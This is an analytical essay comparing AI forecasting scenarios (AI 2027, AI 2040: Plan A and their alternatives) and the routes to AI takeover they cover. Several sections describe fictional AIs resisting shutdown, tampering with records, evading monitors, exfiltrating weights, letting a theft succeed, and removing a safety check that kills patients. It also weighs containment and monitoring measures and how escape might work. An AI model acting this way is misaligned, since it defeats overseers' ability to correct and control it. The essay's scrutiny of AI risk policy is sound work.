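| Rival's distance behind | Longest halt before the rival draws level | Position after a three-month halt |
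|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | Rival 2 months ahead |
| 2 months | 2 months | Rival 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | 12 months | Leader 9 months ahead |

The two-month case matches the slowdown ending quite well. OpenBrain changes course in October, loses its lead by December, and needs other companies' chips to get it back.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it continues at a fraction *r* of the rival's pace, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *r*) months. At half the rival's pace, a two-month lead lasts four months, and after three months of safety work the leader is still half a month ahead. The chief executive's compromise relies on similar reasoning. It is weak because OpenBrain would be using Agent-4, the model under suspicion, to keep up the pace.

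Measuring the gap in months also understates how much is at stake. When AI makes DeepCent's research ten times faster, two months contain 20 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. If American intelligence misjudges the gap by two weeks, the error amounts to about five months of normal research.

Agent-4 and the strength of the evidence against it are the same in every row of the table, but a sensible committee's decision would depend on the length of the lead. With a 12-month lead, it could take Agent-4 out of use, investigate for a few months and lose little. With a one-month lead, even the worried researchers would have to explain how they meant to stop China as well. A two-month lead is slightly too short for the necessary halt, which makes a close vote believable. That length suits the story, but the compute estimates and the theft are independent reasons for a small gap.

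Other plausible estimates of the gap between companies would mostly make stopping harder. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only one month behind, because several companies were then competing for first place. Harms also expects no clear leader, with competitors less than two months behind in January 2027. If the gaps are that small, a company that stops alone will lose its position within weeks, and a useful pause would have to bind the whole industry.

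A longer lead carries its own risk, as Aschenbrenner also acknowledged, because a rival that expects to lose may attack first. Alexander thinks even a three-month American lead could make China consider attacking. In the slowdown ending, China does consider war once it fears that OpenBrain's extra compute will put America permanently ahead. A 12-month lead would give researchers the most time, but it would also give the rival the most time to foresee defeat and respond.

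### How much luck does the slowdown need?

Harms considers only the race ending realistic. He calls the slowdown ending an exercise in hope and thinks it contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He does not object to such exercises as long as readers know what they are.

Harms's most specific objection is to Agent-4 staying in its datacentre. He points out that a real Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to copy itself elsewhere beforehand and to arrange retaliation in case its owners turn it off. Countries such as India or Russia might then agree to host it in exchange for its services.

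Part of this objection can be answered. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at politics, and the committee might decide where Agent-4 can't observe it. But Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, so it is well placed to prepare an escape. The AI Futures Project also seems to have reconsidered, since its 2026 variant lists the shutdown of Agent-4 as a departure from *AI 2027*.

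Harms also expects political leaders to treat misalignment as a management problem that calls for better oversight, not as a reason to build a different kind of mind. If one country rolls back its models, he expects the other to overtake it. If both pause, he thinks enthusiasts will take the models abroad and restart there, so only a global moratorium would be likely to work, and that would be extremely hard to achieve. This objection to a joint pause applies to most plans for a pause, including ones far more careful than the committee's.

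The researchers choose training methods for Safer-1 and its successors by reading the models' thoughts. Harms supports keeping the reasoning in English, but warns that if people select hard for models whose thoughts look safe, they may end up with models that have learned to make their thoughts look safe. That would make reading the thoughts less reliable, and the whole recovery depends on it. In the story, the researchers reduce this problem by not training the thoughts directly, but they still keep the methods that produce reassuring thoughts and drop the others.

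The authors concede much of this. They describe the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humanity might muddle through with luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and they admit that the ending's assumptions about alignment are optimistic. They disagree with Harms mainly about degree, and he guesses that he finds the ending only somewhat less realistic than they do.

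The slowdown ending is less plausible than the race ending partly because of the order in which they were written. The race ending came first and could follow the most likely next step at each point. The slowdown ending had to keep humans in control, so it relies on luck wherever the most likely step would have led to disaster.

The step-by-step method has a weakness too, because a story can be improbable even when every step looks likely. Harms compares this to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long projects take because they imagine them going smoothly. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of about 11%. The race ending can therefore be more plausible than the slowdown ending and still be improbable in its details.

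### Preferring a choice without recommending the story

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote the content of both endings, and Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The main page of *AI 2027* mentions about 25 tabletop exercises, and its team page mentions more than a dozen, with hundreds of different participants. These counts are compatible, but neither page includes the games' outcomes, which Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile. If most groups reached a crisis like the one over Agent-4 and then voted to continue, the race ending would have some support beyond the authors' own judgement, though people playing a game may take risks they would avoid in office.

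The authors say they prefer the slowdown choice but deny that they are recommending anything. These positions are consistent, because a person can favor slowing down and still disapprove of how it is done. The slowdown ending supports their denial because it makes slowing down look unappealing. The pause lasts a few months, the President rejects a compromise, and OpenBrain builds superintelligence by relying on safety arguments that AIs mostly wrote. The authors promised separate recommendations that would look quite different. They also wrote that the slowdown ending resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for, which they did not mean as praise.

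AI 2027 splits into its two endings at the slowdown vote, which makes the decision to slow down the only visible difference between prosperity and extinction. That choice of where to split the story is better evidence of influence than anything in the endings. The authors explored many other branches while writing and could have published a different one. A split over the theft in February 2027 would have led readers to compare two levels of security, and a split over neuralese in March would have led them to compare two ways of designing a model.

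AI 2027 may also include the October meeting simply because a hopeful alternative to the race ending needed a late turning point, while people could still switch Agent-4 off. This explanation doesn't depend on what the authors thought about pauses.

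## What changes when a scenario is written to recommend a policy, as AI 2040: Plan A was?

Plan A started from policy preferences, while it is debatable whether such preferences shaped *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project had a rough idea of what it wanted the US government to do, and wrote a scenario running from 2027 to 2040 to see whether it could work. Thomas Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, according to Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide from the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL. Such a scenario can be good evidence of whether a policy is coherent, but not of what will happen.

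### Testing a policy by telling its story

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project published while still writing Plan A, says that someone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and should worry if they can't. The project calls this practice scenario scrutiny. Managing to write such a story proves little about the policy. Similarly, a construction firm doesn't deserve a contract just because it submitted a blueprint, but a client can reasonably turn away firms that have none.

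At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. For example, a scenario might have governments retrain workers who lost their jobs to AGI, as they did after earlier waves of automation. This works until the workers have moved into manual jobs and the automated researchers solve robotics. "Beat China to AGI" has a similar problem. The essayist Gwern asks what the winner would do in the year or so before China catches up, and many people who want to win the race have no answer. Aschenbrenner has at least a partial one, since he would use the lead for safety work and offer China a deal.

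### The missing verification technology

When drafting AI 2040: Plan A, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either country had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would need ways for each side to check that the other had stopped, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. They also changed their real-world policy priorities.

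The plan failed this test because its own dates have inspectors using devices before anyone has built them. Anyone who accepts those dates can see the problem, whatever they think about how hard alignment is or what China wants. Fixing it would also require someone in the real world to pay for the devices and build them in time. Engineers can check estimates of what that would take. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the devices would take one to two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, with a further 0.1–1% on the cost of each new datacentre.

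The story can't show that the crash programme would succeed, because the writers decide whether it does. The finished scenario depends on it a little less than the draft apparently did. Hamamoto describes a first year of the deal in which the two countries stop all new training, a crude measure but comparatively easy to verify. Owners declare their chips, inspectors visit, and technicians fit existing datacentres with devices that confirm the datacentres are only running finished models.

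### Why the liability example is weaker

The AI Futures Project also uses the method to dismiss a rival policy, legal liability for AI developers. It imagines the policy in force in October 2027 of *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4 or give up its lead. If Congress had passed a law in 2026 making developers pay for the harm they cause, the law might have prevented some risky public releases by then, but it would not help with this choice.

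The October scene in *AI 2027* can't show how much liability would help, because most of liability's effect comes long before a crisis. It works by making companies expect to pay, and it works best against harms that leave the courts functioning. If the main danger is criminals misusing a public model, a developer that expects to compensate the victims has a good reason to hold the model back. Liability might also have mattered a little in March, when OpenBrain gave up reasoning that people could read, since a company liable for its model has some reason to keep it readable. That reason is weak, though, because OpenBrain was racing and mostly used the model internally.

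Plan A would fail the same test, because by October 2027 there isn't a year or two left to build verification devices. It works in its own scenario, where negotiations start in 2029 and automated AI research would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

Hamamoto explains that the team chose 2030 because, when work began, Larsen gave roughly even odds that AI would move as fast as the scenario depicts by that year. 2027 was the equivalent year for Kokotajlo in the earlier scenario. There is no sign that the team chose the later date to help its plan, but the extra years do help, since Kokotajlo's current median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the deal in Plan A begins.

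The project concedes much of the point about liability. It accepts that critics might find the chosen scenario implausible or worry mainly about malicious use, because scenario scrutiny is partly meant to expose such disagreements. It also accepts that a modest policy can be worth having as part of a package. Its remaining complaint is about people who already expect a race with misaligned AI and propose liability anyway. That complaint may be fair, but it is much narrower than a finding that liability doesn't matter.

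The project says anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of its method. People rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and someone who has spent a year writing a scenario can imagine it more easily than most people can.

### How the deal works

Plan A regulates hardware because governments can find it. Chipmakers send new chips only to licensed buyers, and both countries audit the factories. Existing chips take more work to track. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first, and within a year inspectors have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800. Laptops and phones stay outside the system unless their production is on course to double, in which case governments might cap it or require designs that are useless for training AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian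 Surveillance State* projects that production will double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

The two countries then move the chips into licensed datacentres, which Scott Alexander calls "whitesites", and each country may audit the other's. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models there, under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time. The companies must publish their training methods, but what customers do with the models stays private. Because the methods are public and progress is slower, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

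Most of the remaining progress in the scenario comes from larger computers. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and 60 billion in 2034. The team prefers this to progress through better algorithms because a government can switch off a datacentre, but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. Compulsory publication is supposed to slow algorithmic progress, since a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can read about. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement on the forum LessWrong, a podcast host reports that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has since accepted that most of this slowdown would have to come from regulation.

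In 2035, AIs match the best human experts in every field, and the two governments stop allowing more capable ones. The team relies on containing these AIs rather than assuming they are aligned. They run in datacentres whose outside connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and people constantly test the defences. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why scaling stops at this level. Vast numbers of expert-level AIs then spend several years on alignment research.

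The year in the title of *AI 2040: Plan A* is one of the least important parts of its recommendation. In the scenario, the researchers are confident enough by 2040 to hand some powers to aligned AIs, including a veto over the use of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. Alexander admits in *Introducing Plan A* that superintelligence comes so soon after the handover only for the sake of the narrative. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would wait until then.

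### The chips nobody finds

Alexander reports an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, but Hamamoto notes that in the main text of Plan A, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. In the story, about 1% of chip sales can't be traced to a destination, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had retired the chips. Analysts find half of these chips in datacentres that show up on satellite images. The governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

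Alexander's wording suggests that the 1.5% refers to each country's own chips. China, with 8% of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, would then be hiding about 240,000, or about half of the roughly 500,000 assumed in the AI Futures Project's branch about a secret Chinese project. If the 1.5% refers to the world's total instead, it comes to three million, more than OpenBrain's entire network in late 2025 in *AI 2027*.

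One reader of that branch asked why the cheats would need more than ten years to do what an open race would do in about one, especially when everyone else has to publish their methods. The team answered that compute drives progress. At the start of 2029, about 100 million H100-equivalents are doing AI research, 200 times as many as the cheats' secret project has. One of the main reasons the plan holds algorithms back is that the cheats could copy a better algorithm but not a larger datacentre. The team also expects lie detectors and improved monitoring to reveal any hidden project by 2040.

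The hidden chips therefore give the deal a deadline. Alexander says the team calculates that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal has to produce trustworthy AI before then. The deadline would come sooner if more chips were hidden or if someone found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware.

The deal might not last that long anyway. Alexander points to the last US–Russia nuclear arms treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear agreement, which barely lasted two years. Eli Lifland, a co-author, puts the risk that the AI deal collapses or largely stops working within five years at 35–40%. If that risk stayed constant, it would be about 60% over ten years, though he thinks better AI could help stabilise the deal.

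A collapse would be more dangerous the longer the deal had lasted, because compute would have kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. In this calculation, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster.

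Plan A tries to prevent this with "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its new datacentres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips also stop running unless the other country regularly gives permission. If one side cheats, both lose the computers they have built since the deal, and the world goes back to something like its position in 2029.

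The name suggests a comparison with nuclear deterrence, which Forethought argues counts against the plan. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because its rival would strike back. By the same reasoning, a president who caught China cheating would hesitate to destroy its datacentres, because China would then destroy America's. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. The threat is credible only if leaders still fear a fast intelligence explosion more than ruin, and they may have days or less to decide.

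The hardest trade-off in the plan is that letting compute grow while holding algorithms back protects the deal against a small secret project but makes an open breakdown of the deal much worse. Forethought is still sympathetic to Plan A overall and thinks its basic case for slowing down is sound.

### Wise Americans and believable Chinese leaders

It makes sense for a scenario that recommends a policy to the United States to show the country making only good choices, because it has to assume the advice is taken in order to examine the effects. *AI 2040: Plan A* makes roughly the same distinction, calling the adoption of Plan A a recommendation and its effects a prediction.

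Plan A still had to show every other government behaving believably, so it had to explain why China would agree to the deal. In the story, Chinese leaders worry about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI much as the Americans do. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. A reader on LessWrong objected that this treats China as one person. Xi Jinping and his circle would have to sign the deal, and they might lose power if it made ordinary citizens rich and spread AI widely. Another reader replied that they could lose far more if America reached superintelligence first. That is a good reply if they believe superintelligence is close, as the plot requires them to by 2029.

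In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the deal to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact, planning together without trusting each other, much as the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project while fighting alongside the United States. The wartime alliance shows that rivals can work together closely, but the allies faced a visible enemy, and their cooperation ended soon after its defeat. Plan A requires at least a decade of cooperation against a danger that may never become visible if the plan works.

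China's consent is probably easier to believe than America's. Under the plan, the US share of the world's compute falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. The United States makes by far the larger sacrifice, and the story simply assumes that it agrees. In *AI 2027*, the President turns down a treaty because the United States is ahead. Plan A has a president who accepts one in a similar position, but the scenario can't show how likely such a president is.

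The plan also depends on the American government acting wisely through several elections and a great deal of administration. One LessWrong commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom joined for environmental reasons. By the time it has found out what the method does, companies in Europe and America have copied it, and no head of government wants a crisis over a slightly worse safety score. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half in this way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly criticises the plan for detailing how governments would see each other's compute but not how they would make decisions. Scenario scrutiny ought to catch this kind of gap, for example by working through what happens if Washington wants to raise the ceiling and Beijing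 doesn't.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought Plan A should at least list its political assumptions. It requires American leaders to believe by 2028 in a race to superintelligence and to connect that race with policy towards China, which the reader thinks few politicians do now. The same reader was surprised that the government doesn't take over the AI companies, given how unpopular the companies are. One alternative in the appendix merges the major American laboratories under the president's control, but as part of a confrontation with China.

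### What the authors think of their own odds

The team does not expect the government to take its advice. The 80,000 Hours interview gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. Hamamoto reports a range of 3–15% from the comparison on the Plan A website, where five of the six authors gave estimates. That comparison also includes Lifland's median estimates of how each plan would turn out if the United States began attempting it in early 2029.

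| Plan | Main idea | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's projects and use the longer lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
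| S | Halt frontier development for years | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

Lifland estimates that even the recommended plan has a more than 25% chance of ending in an AI takeover and only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. The individual authors' estimates of the takeover risk under Plan A range from 19% to 30%. Kokotajlo gives a lower figure in the interview, roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The gap may come from different assumptions about how well governments carry out the plan. Lifland calls his figures rough guesses and is confident only that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

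In the table, each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall chance of takeover by 0.47 points, while a point that moves from D to C+ lowers it by 0.20. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore the better use of effort unless the same work could shift about two and a half times as much probability towards domestic regulation. That is quite possible, since domestic regulation doesn't need China's agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress.

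The case for Plan A also depends on how likely AI takeover is without a deal. Kokotajlo gives humanity a 10% chance of avoiding takeover in a race, while Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55%. Almost any serious delay is worth the risk for Kokotajlo, but a deal that stockpiles compute and then breaks down could be worse than no deal for someone more optimistic than Greenblatt.

### Shutting down, or limiting the chips instead

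Plan S is the alternative the authors take most seriously. In it, a new president seeks a global moratorium and China agrees. Existing models stay in use, but governments forbid large training runs and research into better algorithms. AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. The AI Futures Project said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". It is simpler, because regulators don't have to judge repeatedly which advances are safe.

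AI 2040: Plan A recommends Plan A over Plan S mainly because its authors expect any deal to fail eventually. If a deal fails after three years, researchers will have had the same amount of time under either plan, but much more help from better AIs under Plan A. Someone who thinks a deal could last for generations, or who doubts that AI can do the difficult parts of alignment research, has reason to lean towards Plan S.

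A LessWrong commenter proposed a harsher version of Plan A, in which governments would destroy many of the existing chips, along with the chip factories and their machines, and disperse the engineers. If the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another deal. The commenter also trusts governments more to control physical objects than to control ideas. The team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would be insignificant under Plan A, could become powerful if most other chips had been destroyed.

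Less drastic versions let AI development continue but limit the supply of chips. A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on Plan A for months, favours either a version of Plan S or what they call "Plan A*". Plan A* lets researchers keep improving algorithms but slows them with tight limits on compute, which the contributor thinks could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Forethought leans the same way for the early years of a deal. Governments can add datacentres later if needed, but they will find it very hard to demolish those that already support the economy. However, progress through algorithms may produce models whose reasoning people can't read, and a secret project can steal an algorithm more easily than a datacentre.

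All of these variants rely on controlling compute, but Plan A calls for more chips and fewer new ideas, while Plan A* calls for fewer chips. A government can therefore be persuaded of the need for compute governance and still be unsure whether to build datacentres or ban them.

### What the team cut for Washington

The team moved the material on dividing up the galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement for the sake of Washington readers. That material even covers the type of auction that would decide who gets how many galaxies.

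Smaller adjustments affected the name and distribution of the payments that support people after AI takes their jobs. Alexander says someone warned him against the term "universal basic income" (UBI), and the plan calls the payments a "citizen's dividend". People outside the United States receive far less. The authors don't consider this fair and call it a concession to political reality.

None of these changes removed a way for AI to take over, but a less noticeable omission affects the choice between policies. Plan S doesn't mention enhancing human intelligence, such as through genetic selection or engineering, which some readers see as the best use of a long halt. When readers asked Kokotajlo why, he said he considers it less important than they do, and that he was also "a bit reticent" because the topic would upset people. His doubts about its importance may well have been enough to keep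 it out. But for readers who think smarter people could solve alignment, the omission removes one of the main reasons to prefer a long shutdown to Plan A.

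## Which routes to AI takeover do these stories leave out or play down?

Plan S leaves out a possible remedy, but scenarios can also leave out or play down dangers. A text may omit a route to takeover entirely, or mention it only in passing, perhaps in a box or footnote. Or the characters may notice the danger, but the ending would be the same without it. *Situational Awareness* has no plot and Plan A ends well by design, so for those two the test is whether the danger changes the recommendations.

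| Route | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of human influence | Absent | Present without effect | Included in part: replaces lost wages |
| Several misaligned AIs competing | Absent | Included in part: one AI per country | Present without effect |
| Efficient algorithm on modest hardware | Absent | Aside | Included |
| Escaped or released copies | Aside | Present without effect | Included |
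| People seizing power through AI | Included | Included | Included |

Every route appears in at least one of the three texts, and all three treat human power grabs as a serious risk. *AI 2027* covers more than a plot summary would suggest, because much of its material is in expandable boxes and more than 150 footnotes.

### Losing influence without a plot

Agent-4 schemes against its makers, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to takeover in which no AI has to scheme. The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a selfish government has some reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

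AI removes the need for people a little at a time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI takes business from competitors that don't. As wages shrink, governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to everyone else. AIs also write more of what people read and become their companions, so they shape what people want. These changes reinforce one another, since people who no longer matter to the economy will find it harder to win laws that protect their place in it. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, but most people might eventually want to change course and be unable to.

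One objection is that people would still own the machines. If the AIs obey their owners, power has passed to a few people, not to AI. The answer to this depends on competition. An owner who insists on making every decision will lose to one who lets the AI decide, so even the owners may end up in charge in name only. How far that would go is uncertain, because people could keep some decisions if the owners could agree among themselves or a government regulated them all.

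In both endings of *AI 2027*, people come to depend on AI, but neither ending suggests that depending on an honest AI would end badly. In the slowdown ending, by 2029, the government can expect almost all its revenue to come from AI, like a poor country with giant oil fields. Some citizens want to ask the superintelligence what humanity should do next, and others object that this would let an AI decide humanity's future. The story then moves on to a bloodless coup in China and the settling of the solar system. Dependence matters more in the race ending, where almost everyone with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours a day, but Agent-5 is already seeking control and uses their dependence to get it.

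The four hooks mostly miss this route. There is no theft to prevent and no single training run to forbid, since each model may be safe by itself. A race makes this worse, because a government that keeps people in its offices and army may fall behind one that replaces them with AI.

A slowdown gives people time to build new institutions, but it could also do harm. Plan A holds back superintelligence while weaker AI spreads through the economy. 80,000 Hours describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, in which only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Most Americans would therefore lose their economic leverage during the decade that the plan gains for alignment research. The plan aims to spread the technology's power widely and keep the changes reversible. Its citizen's dividend replaces lost income but not the ability to strike, so the public's power would depend largely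 on elections continuing to matter.

### More than one company, and more than one schemer

*AI 2027* includes a misaligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese AI that reach an agreement with each other, but it leaves out serious competition inside the United States. Gatlen, who wrote a long response to the scenario, finds this inconsistent. If the intelligence explosion turns small leads into enormous gaps, it is odd that DeepCent stays close while companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind disappear from the story. The theft of Agent-2 explains some of DeepCent's strength, but the American companies could also learn from OpenBrain's released models and hire its staff.

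Steven Veld explored this possibility in a January 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project. In it, two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are a month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 also resists shutdown, alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, and the American government is somewhat more competent.

Competition has mixed effects on safety in Veld's story. Elaris finds that neuralese makes bad behaviour harder to catch, so it keeps its models reasoning in text. This slows its research, and by August it has switched to neuralese, but only after borrowing NeuroMorph's methods for detecting deception. NeuroMorph's model Neuro-2 updates the software that dispenses medicine in a hospital network. To make the program faster, it removes a safety check that it knows might matter, and four patients die. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Competition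 also means that there is a rival with a safer model to take over from the leading company, which turns out to be important in the story.

In September, Agent-4 works out that OpenBrain may soon shut it down. If it escaped on its own, it would have little compute, no alibi and no powerful allies. But it helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it lets the next Chinese theft attempt succeed and covers the thieves' tracks. DeepCent's own model, Deep-1, is also misaligned and already does most of the company's work. Deep-1 evades its monitors, talks to the stolen copies of Agent-4 and agrees to work with them.

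The American government, which knows nothing of this, has Agent-4 and Elaris's model Elara-3 examine each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and tries to make Elara-3 look suspicious. Government scientists find the results ambiguous but think Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then, Deep-1 has learned enough from Agent-4 to put China ahead for the first time. Before DeepCent also freezes its copies, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies around the world.

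The President responds by making OpenBrain sell most of its compute to Elaris, whose model looks increasingly trustworthy. The AIs eventually agree on a treaty. One reader of the scenario describes a new AI called Consensus-1 that rules the Earth and limits who may use the resources of space. Agent-4 may take up to a quarter of those resources and DeepCent's AI up to half, while people share the rest.

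All four measures appear in Veld's scenario, but they work differently than in *AI 2027*. Security against theft fails because the AI in charge of it wants the theft to happen. A shutdown order reaches only OpenBrain's copies of the AI. Control over chips still helps, since the government can move them to the company with the best-behaved model, but it has to know which company that is. Testing models for misalignment therefore matters more than in *AI 2027*, where no other American company has a comparable model for the government to fall back on.

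Gatlen doubts that misaligned AIs could make such treaties. DeepCent's AI would be weaker than Agent-5, so it couldn't check whether Agent-5 was building their joint successor honestly. Combining two sets of values might also take years, because a model's values are hard to separate from the rest of it. Gatlen imagines a simpler deal in which a lottery decides which AI survives. Suppose that in a fight Agent-5 would win 40% of the time, DeepCent's AI would win 10% of the time, and both would be destroyed the other 50%. A lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80% chance and DeepCent's AI a 20% chance would double each side's chances. But the loser would have to let itself be deleted, and no one stronger could enforce the result.

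If Gatlen is right, the AIs may fight instead of dividing the future between them. A fight could warn people while they can still act, or it could kill a great many of them, since DeepCent's AI might get China to bomb American datacentres. A scenario with one scheming AI per country can't address whether the two would fight, because it has to assume an answer. The estimates in the post are intuitions, as Gatlen says.

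### Escape, and models already in use

An AI escapes by copying its weights to computers that its developer doesn't control. It then needs chips to run on, which it can hack or rent, and some way to avoid discovery. *Situational Awareness* includes this kind of escape in a short list of things that might go wrong.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could probably break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it tried, though it might not last many weeks. In August, American officials worry that a rogue AI might ally with a foreign power. A footnote compares this to the conquistador Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital and came back with an army drawn mostly from the Aztecs' local enemies. The officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for the company's datacentres. The story doesn't develop any of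 this further, because no model in it tries to escape.

The critic SE Gyges considers this a serious weakness. Agent-4 consists of hundreds of thousands of superhuman programmers with good network access. Gyges asks why it doesn't leave, hide messages for its successors, earn money, bribe executives or offer itself to another company. In the story, it is dangerous mainly because of what it might do to the next training run, and Gyges thinks only people who never consider any other kind of danger would write it this way.

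A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that Agent-4 is busy working on a loyal Agent-5, which would have led to a takeover if nobody had caught it. Gyges also says that the story never explains why Agent-4 doesn't escape, but a long footnote in *AI 2027* does explain it. The footnote argues that people would eventually notice, and that this would do the AI more harm than the escape did it good. The danger also continues after training, since Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and may blackmail an official.

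Gyges still has a point about timing, because staying put makes sense for an AI that people trust but much less for one whose shutdown is under discussion. The same footnote gives three reasons why an AI might try to escape. It might struggle to align its successor with itself. It might expect a mild response if caught, because a company in a race would retrain the remaining copies hastily. And copies outside the datacentre could act quickly without permission. By October 2027, at least the last two reasons apply to Agent-4.

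Gatlen expects weaker models to try to escape first and thinks the company might catch some of them. That would change the plot considerably, because the Oversight Committee has only ambiguous test results in October, and a failed escape a few months earlier would have been much harder to dismiss.

Security against theft also gives some protection against escape. OpenBrain's slowed connections would delay an escaping model as much as a thief. But Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, as it does in Veld's version. Control over chips is a useful second barrier because an escaped copy needs hardware, and Plan A's licensed and inspected datacentres would leave it few places to run undetected. A race weakens that barrier because a rival government then has a reason to host the copy. A slowdown may even encourage escape, because an AI threatened with shutdown has a reason to make copies elsewhere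 that would keep running after the original is switched off.

Models that companies release on purpose are a related danger. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public in response to products from its American competitors. A week earlier, it had given the model to outside evaluators, one of whom trained it further on public data about biological weapons. That version gave amateurs alarmingly good instructions for designing a bioweapon. The government thinks terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The model resists misuse while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, and in the story no one steals it. Gyges finds it strange that even the hopeful ending includes selling such a model to anyone with a credit card.

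A terrorist attack of this kind would be a catastrophe but not an AI takeover, unless the damage left AIs in charge. Veld's hospital deaths are a better example of how released models could affect the outcome. They lead Congress to require AI companies to hand over the weights of their leading models for national security tests, months before anyone has to decide about Agent-4. In that story, a smaller disaster with a released model makes a takeover somewhat easier to prevent. The four hooks deal poorly with released models, because a company can release a dangerous model without starting a new training run or having its weights stolen. A rule requiring testing before release would address the problem more directly.

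### A better algorithm on a few thousand chips

Compute governance depends on dangerous AI needing many chips. It does today, but the human brain learns with far less computation than even Agent-4, so a better learning algorithm could in principle produce dangerous AI on a modest cluster.

*AI 2027* estimates that human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. A working H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. By this rough measure, a company just below Plan A's inspection threshold of about 2,800 H100-equivalents could train a human-level AI in about ten days if its algorithm were as efficient as the brain. With Agent-4's algorithm, which is 4,000 times less efficient, the company would need more than a century.

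The company would still be a long way from superintelligence. Its chips could run about 1,100 human-level AIs at human speed. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, so the small company would have less than a ten-thousandth of that capacity. All of this depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power and on an algorithm that nobody has found.

A government could hide much more compute. In the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*, one reader noted that the estimated 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million brains. Someone replied with Plan A's usual argument for building up chips, which is that secret projects can copy an algorithm but not a datacentre.

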